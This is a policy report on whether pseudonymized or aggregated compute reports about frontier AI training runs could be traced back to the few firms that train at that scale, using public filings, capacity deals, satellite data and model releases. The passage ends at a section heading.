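# Re-identification risk in compute reporting when only a handful of firms train at frontier scale

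## What a compute report contains and how it can hide the customer

A compute report is a record that a cloud company or an AI developer sends to a public authority about a very large AI training run, or about a customer who rents enough chips for one. The record holds facts that the customer would rather keep from competitors, and two common methods can hide the customer's identity. Pseudonymization replaces the name with a code and keeps the other details. Aggregation publishes only totals, counts or averages over several firms. Hospitals and census offices have long used both, mostly on data about thousands or millions of people. But only a handful of firms train AI models at the largest scale, and much about their chips and data centers is public. Someone who follows the industry may therefore be able to work out which firm a nameless record or total refers to, which is called re-identification.

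### How a provider sees a training run

Compute means the computing power used to train or run AI models. During training, chips process a large body of text and other data, adjusting the model's parameters step by step. These parameters are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. A training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (short for floating-point operations). "Frontier scale" refers to the size of the largest developers' runs, which in 2026 is roughly 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) or more.

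Some developers own their data centers. Others rent from a compute provider, usually a cloud company such as Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or Amazon Web Services. A provider is very unlikely to overlook a customer of this size. Egan and Heim point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that anyone who needs thousands of chips has to request them in advance, usually negotiates with a sales team, and wants the chips in one closely connected cluster. The provider bills by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), and chip-hours can be converted into FLOP.

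Chip-hours can be converted to FLOP with simple arithmetic. Nvidia's B200, a chip for AI data centers, can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training. No run keeps its chips fully busy, so suppose a run reaches 40 percent of that maximum. One chip-hour then yields 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds, or about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP. A customer who rents 50,000 of these chips for 90 days pays for 108 million chip-hours, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

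The provider knows the chip-hours exactly, but the 40 percent is a guess. The bill also covers more than the final run, because developers test and revise as they go. Egan and Heim note that a customer's total use could be two to four times what the training itself takes. An estimate from billing alone is therefore rough and probably overstates the compute used in the training run.

Providers can tell somewhat more than the quantity of compute a customer uses. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing information and basic technical data on how the hardware runs would probably let a provider distinguish large-scale training from inference (running a finished model). The provider can't learn finer details, such as what data a model was trained on, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

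### The know-your-customer proposal of 2023

Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted the US government to use what cloud providers can see. They modeled their proposal on banking's know-your-customer rules, which require banks to verify who their clients are and report suspicious activity. They wanted to close two gaps. Chinese companies that US export controls kept from buying the best AI chips could still rent them through the cloud. The government also had no reliable way to know who was building the most capable models.

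The scheme would set a threshold of total FLOP, at first about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the leading models. Providers would track each large customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. For each customer above the threshold, the provider would record the company name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and board members, tax number, the identities and home addresses of key personnel and owners, and a general description of what the compute was for.

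Most of this would stay with the provider. Egan and Heim proposed reports to the government only for customers who matched an official "high-risk" profile. Possible criteria included a place on a sanctions or export-control list, strong links to a country of concern, and money from an unclear source. A broader suggested criterion was a request for significantly more compute than developers typically use for current cutting-edge models. A well-known American developer preparing its next model could meet it without having done anything suspicious.

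The proposal's main privacy claim is that providers would not need to look at a customer's code or data. They would rely on chip-hours, the type of cluster and how its chips connect, all of which they know from the order. The claim is correct, but it doesn't cover the customer's identity or the size of the run, and a developer may guard the size of its next run as closely as its code.

Egan and Heim also expected the scheme to affect only a small number of customers at a small number of US providers. They thought most cloud customers would stay far below the threshold and nearly all the rest would far exceed it. They saw this as an advantage because the cost of compliance would fall on a few firms that could easily afford it. But it also weakens confidentiality, because the fewer customers who could have produced a record, the easier it is to identify the one that did.

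### What became of the US reporting rules

On October 30, 2023, the same month Egan and Heim's paper came out, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It directed the Department of Commerce to collect information from cloud providers about their foreign customers and from AI developers about themselves.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud providers in January 2024. The rule, archived in AGORA's public collection of AI policy documents as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have given US providers 15 days to report any transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. It set no FLOP threshold and left the technical conditions to later notices. Accounts whose customer and owners were all US persons were exempt, so a provider would not have had to report a purely American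 developer's own runs.

The rule for developers followed in September 2024. It would have required companies to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, every quarter if they planned a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP within six months (Federal Register, 2024). Owners of very large computing clusters would have had the same duty. BIS would then have sent questions, with 30 days to answer, and it expected at most 15 companies to report. Some such reports already exist, because BIS sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning models of this kind.

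President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls it "now-repealed." Neither proposed rule appears to have become final, and in March 2025 AGORA still listed the one for cloud providers as proposed. The revocation did not affect every part of the rules equally. BIS traces the identity checks on foreign cloud customers to an earlier order, 13984, and only the records on AI training to 14110. The developer rule was based on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, which a later administration could use again.

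Since then US policy has moved toward export licenses. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China makes license applicants confirm that no prohibited party will get remote access to the chips (Mayer Brown, 2026). A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

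To comply, a data center operator has to know who ultimately owns a customer and how much compute that customer uses. Licensing may therefore lead to some of the record keeping that Egan and Heim wanted. But supplying chips to certain customers triggers the new duty, and reports on individual training runs remain a proposal in US federal policy.

### One record in three forms

The January 2024 rule came closest to a finished reporting form. It covered the customer's name, address, owners, means of payment, internet addresses and security practices. It also covered the training run's estimated number of operations, expected start and completion dates, and AI chip model. The provider files the report and is named in it. The only location the rule covered for the run was the origin of the training request, while Executive Order 14110 separately called for the location of large clusters. A typical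 report therefore has six fields that matter for re-identification: customer, provider, total FLOP, chip type, place and dates.

Neither rule hid the customer from the Commerce Department. The January 2024 text defines "disassociability," roughly the processing of data without linking it to individuals or devices, but the reporting form begins with the customer's name. Codes and totals become relevant when the agency shares a record or publishes figures from it, or under a stricter design in which only the provider holds the key linking codes to customers. Heim and colleagues, for instance, mention insight into national trends in compute use as one benefit of provider records, and a government would normally publish such trends as totals.

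The record below is invented, as are the two company names in it. Its FLOP figure is the one from the chip-hour calculation above.

| Field | Named | Pseudonymized | Folded into a total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Halden AI | Customer K-17 | 4 customers |
| Provider | Corvane Cloud | Corvane Cloud | not shown |
| Total FLOP | 3.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^26 for all four |
| Chip type | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B200 | not shown |
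| Place | Ohio | Ohio | United States |
| Dates | March 3 to May 31, 2026 | March 3 to May 31, 2026 | first half of 2026 |

Pseudonymization changes one of the six fields. Aggregation removes or blurs all six, but Halden's 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP still makes up more than a third of the sum.

A reader who wants to identify K-17 starts from the candidate set, the firms that could plausibly be behind the report. Here, those are the firms that could pay for something like 108 million chip-hours. The reader then rules out firms that don't fit by using outside information, which is anything known about the candidates from sources other than the report, such as a press release about a data center lease in Ohio or a remark by a former employee.

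Statisticians distinguish two kinds of harm that can follow. In identity disclosure, the reader learns which firm a record belongs to, for example that K-17 is Halden. In attribute disclosure, the reader learns a new fact about a firm, for example that Halden spent 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP on a run that ended in May. The first usually leads to the second, but either can happen alone. If Halden has already announced the size, site and dates of its run, a reader who identifies K-17 learns very little more. Attribute disclosure can happen alone if the reader knows that K-17 and another customer, K-22, are Halden and one rival, but not which is which. If both records show more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the reader learns that each firm used more than that much compute to train a model.

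### The possible readers

A code name in a government file cannot hide a customer's identity from the compute provider, which signed the contract and sends the bills. Under the January 2024 rule, a foreign reseller could stand between the provider and the customer, and then both the reseller and the provider would know the customer's name. The provider may also be a competitor. Heim and colleagues point to Anthropic's ties with both Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, and Google trains frontier models of its own.

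Staff at the agency that collects the reports may also be able to identify the customer, since people who work on AI policy every day tend to know the industry well. BIS's September 2024 proposal called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited comments on how to collect and store it, though it had companies send their quarterly notices by email.

Other agencies may see the material even where confidentiality law forbids publishing it. BIS carries out its industry surveys at the request of offices in the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and elsewhere. Each has its own sources on the companies, so a record that is ambiguous to one agency may be clear to another.

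If providers shared information with one another, rival companies could receive it through official channels. Egan and Heim favor such sharing because a customer could otherwise split a run among several clouds and stay below the threshold at each. They note that antitrust law might prevent this, and they suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. This protects more than a code name does, but each company still learns which of its customers the other also serves.

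Investors, journalists, and rivals outside any sharing arrangement would normally see only published totals. A rival would like to use them to learn when a competitor's next model is coming, while an investor may care more about how much of a cloud company's business depends on one customer. A leak would expose the pseudonymized records to all of them and to foreign governments. Anyone who obtains the records can keep them for years and compare them with everything the companies and the press publish in the meantime.

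## How many firms could be behind a frontier-scale report

Customer K-17, the invented developer above, used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which took 50,000 leading chips (Nvidia B200s) 90 days. Few firms have that many chips, and most of their names are easy to look up. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a public dataset from a nonprofit research institute, the five developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). SpaceXAI had the least of the five. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 615,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, by the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). K-17's chips equal about 114,000 H100s, so any of the five had enough hardware for several such runs at once.

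The list of five is incomplete. Epoch AI started with American developers because it knows them better, and it has not yet added the leading Chinese ones. It also doesn't know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models, though *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) says the amount could be large given the size of both companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading AI firms in China. Adding all six, plus Microsoft and Amazon, would give a generous candidate set of thirteen firms for K-17.

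The size of a candidate set can be expressed in bits by taking its base-2 logarithm. Each bit corresponds to a yes-or-no question that splits the set in half. Thirteen equally likely firms make log2(13) = 3.7 bits, five make 2.3, two make 1, and one makes 0, which means the reader knows the name. A nameless record that could belong to anyone alive starts at about 33 bits, so code names can work tolerably well in medicine. After a hospital publishes a patient's birth year and home state, tens of thousands of people typically still fit. K-17 starts at only two to four bits, and a reader who rules out half the candidates removes one bit.

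### Thirty-three models from twelve firms

A second way to find the candidates is to look at who has already trained a model at this scale. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. It found them by checking recent releases from developers with enough hardware, the top-ranked models on the main benchmarks, and the most-downloaded open models. It calculated compute from the model's size and the amount of training data where the developer had published both. For many others it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models whose compute was known.

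The list is organized by model. Grouped by developer, it comes to twelve firms:

| Developer | Home country | Models on the list | Largest numerical estimate (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | US | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | US | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Meta | US | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| xAI | US | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Inflection | US | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
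| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | US | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Three of the twelve firms, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, trained 19 of the 33 models, so a record known only to describe one of these models probably came from one of those three. Shannon entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty when the odds are unequal. To calculate it, multiply each firm's probability p by log2(1/p), then add up the results. If each firm's probability is its share of the 33 models, the entropy is 3.2 bits, about the same as for nine equally likely firms. If all twelve firms were equally likely, it would be 3.6 bits.

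The list may be missing some firms. Epoch AI found 22 more models that are probably below 10^25 FLOP but could be above it, including the video generators Kling and Seedance. But the list goes back to GPT-4 in early 2023, and a compute report includes dates, so a reader would rule out any firm that had stopped training at this scale before the reported run. For a run in spring 2026, that would exclude Inflection, which is on the list twice but lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

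### Which firms a rule would reach

A reporting rule's public legal scope also narrows the set of possible firms. The two US proposals from 2024 divided the industry by nationality. The cloud rule was about foreign customers, while the developer rule covered "U.S. persons," which the Federal Register notice defined to include companies organized under US law, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Seven of the twelve firms in the table are American and five are foreign. Anyone who knows which rule produced a record can therefore cut the set from twelve to seven for the developer rule, or to five for the cloud rule, without reading any of the record's fields. Huawei would also be an unlikely candidate under the cloud rule because it makes its own AI chips.

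The Commerce Department estimated that the developer rule would cover between zero and 15 companies. The upper figure gives a similar result, 3.9 bits. The lower figure was zero because, according to the notice, 10^26 operations was more than all or virtually all models then in use had taken to train.

Even 15 is probably too high a count of the firms that could be behind a report on a training run, because it includes owners of large clusters. A cloud company could own such a cluster without using it to train its own models. A cluster counted if its theoretical maximum exceeded 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 44,000 B200s at 16-bit precision. There are also few large owners, with Epoch AI estimating that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

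The department expected more companies to pass the thresholds as the technology advanced. But Executive Order 14110 also required it to keep updating the thresholds, which the notice says "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time." If the thresholds rise with the frontier, smaller firms don't have to report, but the number of firms that could be behind a given report stays small.

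### Renters and owners

A firm that trains in its own data centers is not a cloud customer, so it would not appear in a provider's report like the one on K-17. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab mostly run on hardware that their parent companies own, and SpaceXAI mostly uses its group's Colossus data centers in Memphis. If these last three rented nothing from outside their corporate groups, a frontier-scale cloud customer among the five would have to be OpenAI or Anthropic, and K-17's code name would hide only which of the two it was.

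The division between owners and renters was clearer a few years ago. Meta signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025 on, and xAI used Oracle's cloud at least through 2024, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX now rents out some of its capacity, and its customers include Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company. A reader therefore can't rule out any of the five. But a company with huge clusters of its own has less reason to put its largest run on someone else's, so the two renters are still more likely. Smaller developers also rent, but a record of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP excludes nearly all of them.

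The pseudonymized record also includes the provider's name, which can narrow the set of possible firms further. If the provider were SpaceX, the obvious candidates would be Google and Anthropic. Anthropic would be the stronger candidate because it agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both been adding compute providers, which makes them somewhat harder to tell apart. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, two companies that were already Anthropic's main suppliers. A reader who knows the provider can identify the customer if that provider serves only one of the two firms, but has even odds of guessing correctly if it serves both, unless other facts in the record help.

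To cover all frontier training, an authority would also have to require reports from developers and cluster owners, as the September 2024 proposal did. The candidate set for the owners' records would be the firms that train on their own clusters instead of renting from a cloud provider: Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and perhaps Microsoft and Amazon. Combining these records with the cloud providers' reports in one file does not enlarge either candidate set if the form shows whether a provider or a developer filed it.

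### More models without many more firms

All these counts are small partly because training at this scale is new. The first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025. If many more firms follow, code names will protect better than they do now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) offers the most detailed projection, in three scenarios:

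| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |

The projection first estimates the compute of each year's largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of the run. It then assigns smaller amounts to that year's other notable models, following roughly the distribution seen from 2010 to 2024. The counts in the first two rows rise so fast mainly because compute grows across all notable models while the thresholds stay fixed. By 2030, 10^26 FLOP would be an average amount for a notable model. The third row counts models that use more than a tenth of the compute of the year's largest run, and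 this count grows by only 11 percent a year in the median scenario.

These are counts of models, and the number of firms could grow much more slowly. The totals are cumulative, so a developer that trains two large models a year adds ten in five years. In the mid-2025 list, twelve firms accounted for 33 models. Cost also limits entry at the top. In the conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep spending enough for the largest runs. Epoch AI does not forecast the number of developers but lists doing so as future work.

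If a leading firm trains two near-frontier models a year, then roughly five or six firms would produce the median scenario's 11 models in 2030, about as many firms as today. The aggressive scenario's 56 models would come from 28 firms. Picking out one firm among 28 takes 4.8 bits of information, compared with 2.3 bits for one among five, so the larger group hides a firm better, but only by two or three yes-or-no questions. For a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2030, far below the frontier by then, there could be many more candidates in all three scenarios.

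### What a lower threshold would change

Changing the threshold changes the set of possible firms. Twelve firms on the mid-2025 list reach 10^25 FLOP. Eight reach 2 × 10^25 (3 bits), and five reach 5 × 10^25, the same five that have the most compute. Only xAI and Anthropic reach 10^26 (1 bit), and Epoch AI calls its estimate for Anthropic's model speculative. Two is surely too low a count for late 2026. It may also have been too low in 2025, because eight of the OpenAI and Google models on the list have no numerical estimate.

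The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 is still politically contested. Anthropic (2026) recommended in June that the US government place safety obligations on developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The company had earlier called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law SB 53. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers, because it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. The recommended obligations cover testing, publication and security rather than reports from cloud companies, but a compute-reporting rule could easily use the same threshold.

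David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is far too low. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, and says smaller developers would bear costs that richer rivals can absorb. The gap may be closer to fifty times, since the largest run known to Epoch AI, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that an Anthropic-drafted bill with this threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley."

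If Sacks is right, the candidate set would grow to dozens or hundreds of firms, and a code name would start to hide a firm's identity. But Anthropic's recommendation would cover a developer only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup that trained one model just above 10^25 FLOP would not be covered until it passed one of those amounts. More startups will do so as the industry grows, so Sacks may eventually be right, but for the next few years these financial thresholds would probably keep the number of covered firms closer to a dozen than to a hundred.

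Lowering the reporting threshold would do little to protect K-17, because readers could still use the FLOP figure in the record to narrow down which firm filed it. Moving the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP adds ten firms from the mid-2025 list, but seven of them have no listed model above 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a ninth of K-17's total. A reader would quickly set most of those seven aside. The agency could bring them back into consideration by withholding the figure and stating only that the run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but the record would then no longer show the run's size, which is the main thing a compute report is supposed to measure.

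## What the public already knows about each firm's computing capacity

Without its FLOP figure, K-17's record would still show a provider, a chip type, a state and two dates. For the largest developers, much of this information is already public under the firm's name. The companies announce some of it, securities law requires them to disclose more, and reporters and researchers work out much of the rest.

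### Announcements of capacity deals

AI developers have good reason to announce new computing capacity, because customers want to know that a service can keep up with demand and investors want to know that it can grow. In a 2026 funding announcement also published by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, Anthropic listed up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, five more from Google and the chip company Broadcom, and chips in two SpaceX data centers. Companies usually state capacity as electric power, and one gigawatt is enough to run a city the size of San Francisco. *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center at $50 billion or more.

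Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how quickly such details can become public. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings, gives the sequence. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced, without giving a price, that it would use all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed the price in a filing ahead of its public share sale. The passage quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) names Anthropic, a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and a second site, Colossus II. The same day, an Anthropic executive posted that the company would be "scaling up on GB200 capacity" there throughout June, referring to an Nvidia system built around B200-generation chips, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX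 Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12 put the total at about 325,000 chips.

37 days after the first announcement, anyone could look up the customer, the provider, the sites, the number of chips, one of the main chip types, the price and the month the contract started. A compute report on a run at Colossus would have added the size of the run and its exact dates.

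The June figures were accurate but soon out of date. In October Anthropic disclosed that it had amended the contracts and would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. That is about $37 billion a year, two and a half times the June price.

Other announcements are less precise. Anthropic (2026) said only that the "vast majority" of the new capacity from its deal for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, would be in the United States. Announcements also describe future capacity, some of which may never arrive. In November 2026 the analyst Nick Patience noted that Anthropic could terminate a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which had missed a deadline for a building lease. He also noted that up to $44.6 billion with Nscale, a British provider, depended on financing that Nscale had yet to find. Adding up press releases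 would therefore overstate Anthropic's future capacity, and overstate its current capacity even more.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and describe its main obligations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. The company amended it in November, and its shares began trading on November 19.

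The table shows the largest supply contracts for which the filing gives terms. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from the November 2 amendment, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The other terms come from the October version, as summarized in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
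| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
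| Google and others (further TPU capacity) | an estimated $125 to $150 billion | deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | payments depend on delivery and other conditions |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so these figures are firmer than most announcements. The filing also covers equipment leases from Broadcom, worth $161.2 billion according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

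As of the November 10 amendment, purchase and lease obligations totaled $900.9 billion, most of it for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) adds that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. The total is less firm than the three minimums. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that about $213.8 billion of the previous version's $895.4 billion belonged to arrangements that one side could still end or that depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits.

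The start dates of contracts may be more useful than the amounts for identifying a customer. Anthropic and Microsoft signed their contract in November 2025, but the minimum spending began only a year later. A frontier-scale run recorded on Microsoft's cloud in spring 2026 would therefore more likely be OpenAI's than Anthropic's. The start dates of Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon rule out much less, since Anthropic was already renting from both under older agreements.

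Rivals can also learn about future capacity from the contracts. Anthropic secures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), so a competitor who read the IPO filing in October 2026 could learn something about Anthropic's capacity in late 2027 and early 2028.

The filing is much less informative about training. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Most of the compute went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). SpaceX's June price works out to about $5.27 per chip-hour ($1.25 billion divided by 325,000 chips and 730 hours). At that price, K-17's 108 million chip-hours would cost about $570 million, or 6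 percent of Anthropic's bill for the half-year. The accounts show that Anthropic could have paid for a run like K-17's several times over, but not whether it did.

Anthropic has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are both its suppliers and its competitors, may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

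### Supplier filings, lenders and the press

A developer can't control disclosure alone, because most of its big suppliers also file with the SEC. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November 10 prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 relationships, treating an investment and a cloud contract with the same company as two. Both sides named each other in four cases, only Anthropic named the partner in eight, neither named the other in two, and only the partner named Anthropic in four. For instance, Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention the cloud company Akamai, but Akamai's filings name Anthropic, which has committed about $11.6 billion to it. Some suppliers report a very large customer without naming it, as SpaceX has done since June.

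Because Anthropic is a young company, Google and Broadcom have agreed to absorb part of the losses if it or its data center partner Fluidstack stops paying, according to Epoch AI. Arrangements like this also bring in banks and investors, who will ask which chips the money buys and where they will be installed. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that bankers were still placing with investors months before the prospectus became public. The chips were TPUs, and the sites were reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

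Press reports come earlier than filings, and Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to check some of them. Figures from a draft reached the press about six days before the official version, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit*, collected them:

| Supplier | Draft, as the press reported it | Filing of October 26 | Amendment of November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
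| Amazon | $110 billion | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Google | $111 billion | $114.5 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | $44.9 billion | $44.9 billion |

The press figure for Amazon was right, the one for Google was 3 percent too low, and the one for Microsoft was 31 percent too low. The Microsoft contract may have changed after the draft was written, so the reporters may not have made a mistake. The Google figure rose by another $6.8 billion within a week of the filing, which suggests that the contracts were still changing.

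Totals are harder to get right than single contracts. In early September, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up the deals that were public or that reporters had uncovered. Eight weeks later, the official total was $895.4 billion. Part of the difference arose because the official figure includes leases and other infrastructure, and because Anthropic kept signing contracts in the meantime. But a tally of known deals also leaves out any that are still undisclosed, so it tends to be too low.

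OpenAI was still preparing its own stock listing in the fall of 2026, so the public knew its obligations less exactly. According to Parekh, OpenAI forecast about $750 billion of spending on compute through 2030, up from $665 billion earlier in the year, and told investors in April that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. Parekh also puts Anthropic's new agreements since October 2025 at 14.8 gigawatts or more. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because OpenAI's are forecasts and plans that it can revise, while much of Anthropic's total is under contract.

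OpenAI's main suppliers are publicly known. Microsoft said in October 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of its cloud services. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. Stock traders appear to know the other suppliers too. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had been circulating. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent that day and Oracle's 6 percent, although neither company filed anything that mentioned OpenAI. The timing doesn't prove that the Financial Times report caused the fall, but both companies rent large amounts of compute to OpenAI.

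### Satellite images, permits and power

A data center for frontier training takes a year or more to build and is too large to hide. Nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units visible from above indicate how much power it can draw. Local authorities publish building permits. In the United States, gas turbines and large backup generators usually need air-quality permits too, and these tend to list the equipment. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of Anthropic's planned sites will generate their own power from natural gas, so researchers can also look for permits for that equipment.

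Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate each site's power, location and construction schedule. The largest AI data center it knows of is in New Carlisle, where Amazon provides capacity for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, a cost of about $35 billion, and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. K-17's run would have taken up about a sixth of the site's capacity.

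Because construction is slow, these methods often reveal capacity well before anyone can use it. They show a site's location and power capacity well, its chips less well, and its tenant usually not at all. At New Carlisle, for example, Amazon's role doesn't reveal Anthropic's, which became public through the companies. Tenants can also change before a site opens, so an early attribution may be wrong. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic signed a $45 billion deal with Nscale for a project in West Virginia that had earlier been linked to Microsoft.

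Landlords often reveal which AI firm is using a data center. Parekh mentions a 401-megawatt lease between Anthropic and TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, for a site in Kentucky. One AI tenant can account for most of such a company's business, which gives it a strong reason to tell shareholders who the tenant is.

### Model releases

When a developer releases a model, the public learns that a training run ended some time earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after seven months of testing and further work. Developers now release models much more often, so the delay is probably shorter. Someone trying to find a model's main training run in a file of anonymous records would probably start with runs that ended in the six months or so before its release.

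Outsiders can use a model's release date to estimate when its training run ended, but only to within a few months. This method misses runs that failed or produced a model for internal use. Outsiders also estimate a run's size from the finished model, but those estimates are even less precise.

Occasionally a company discloses the time and place of a training run while it is still under way. SpaceX's May 2026 filing, in the passage Willison quotes, describes Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II." SpaceX wanted to show investors that it could use its compute for its own models and rent some of it out. A record that replaced SpaceX's name with a code but showed the site and the dates would have concealed very little, because the company had already published both.

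### How Epoch AI turns this into chips

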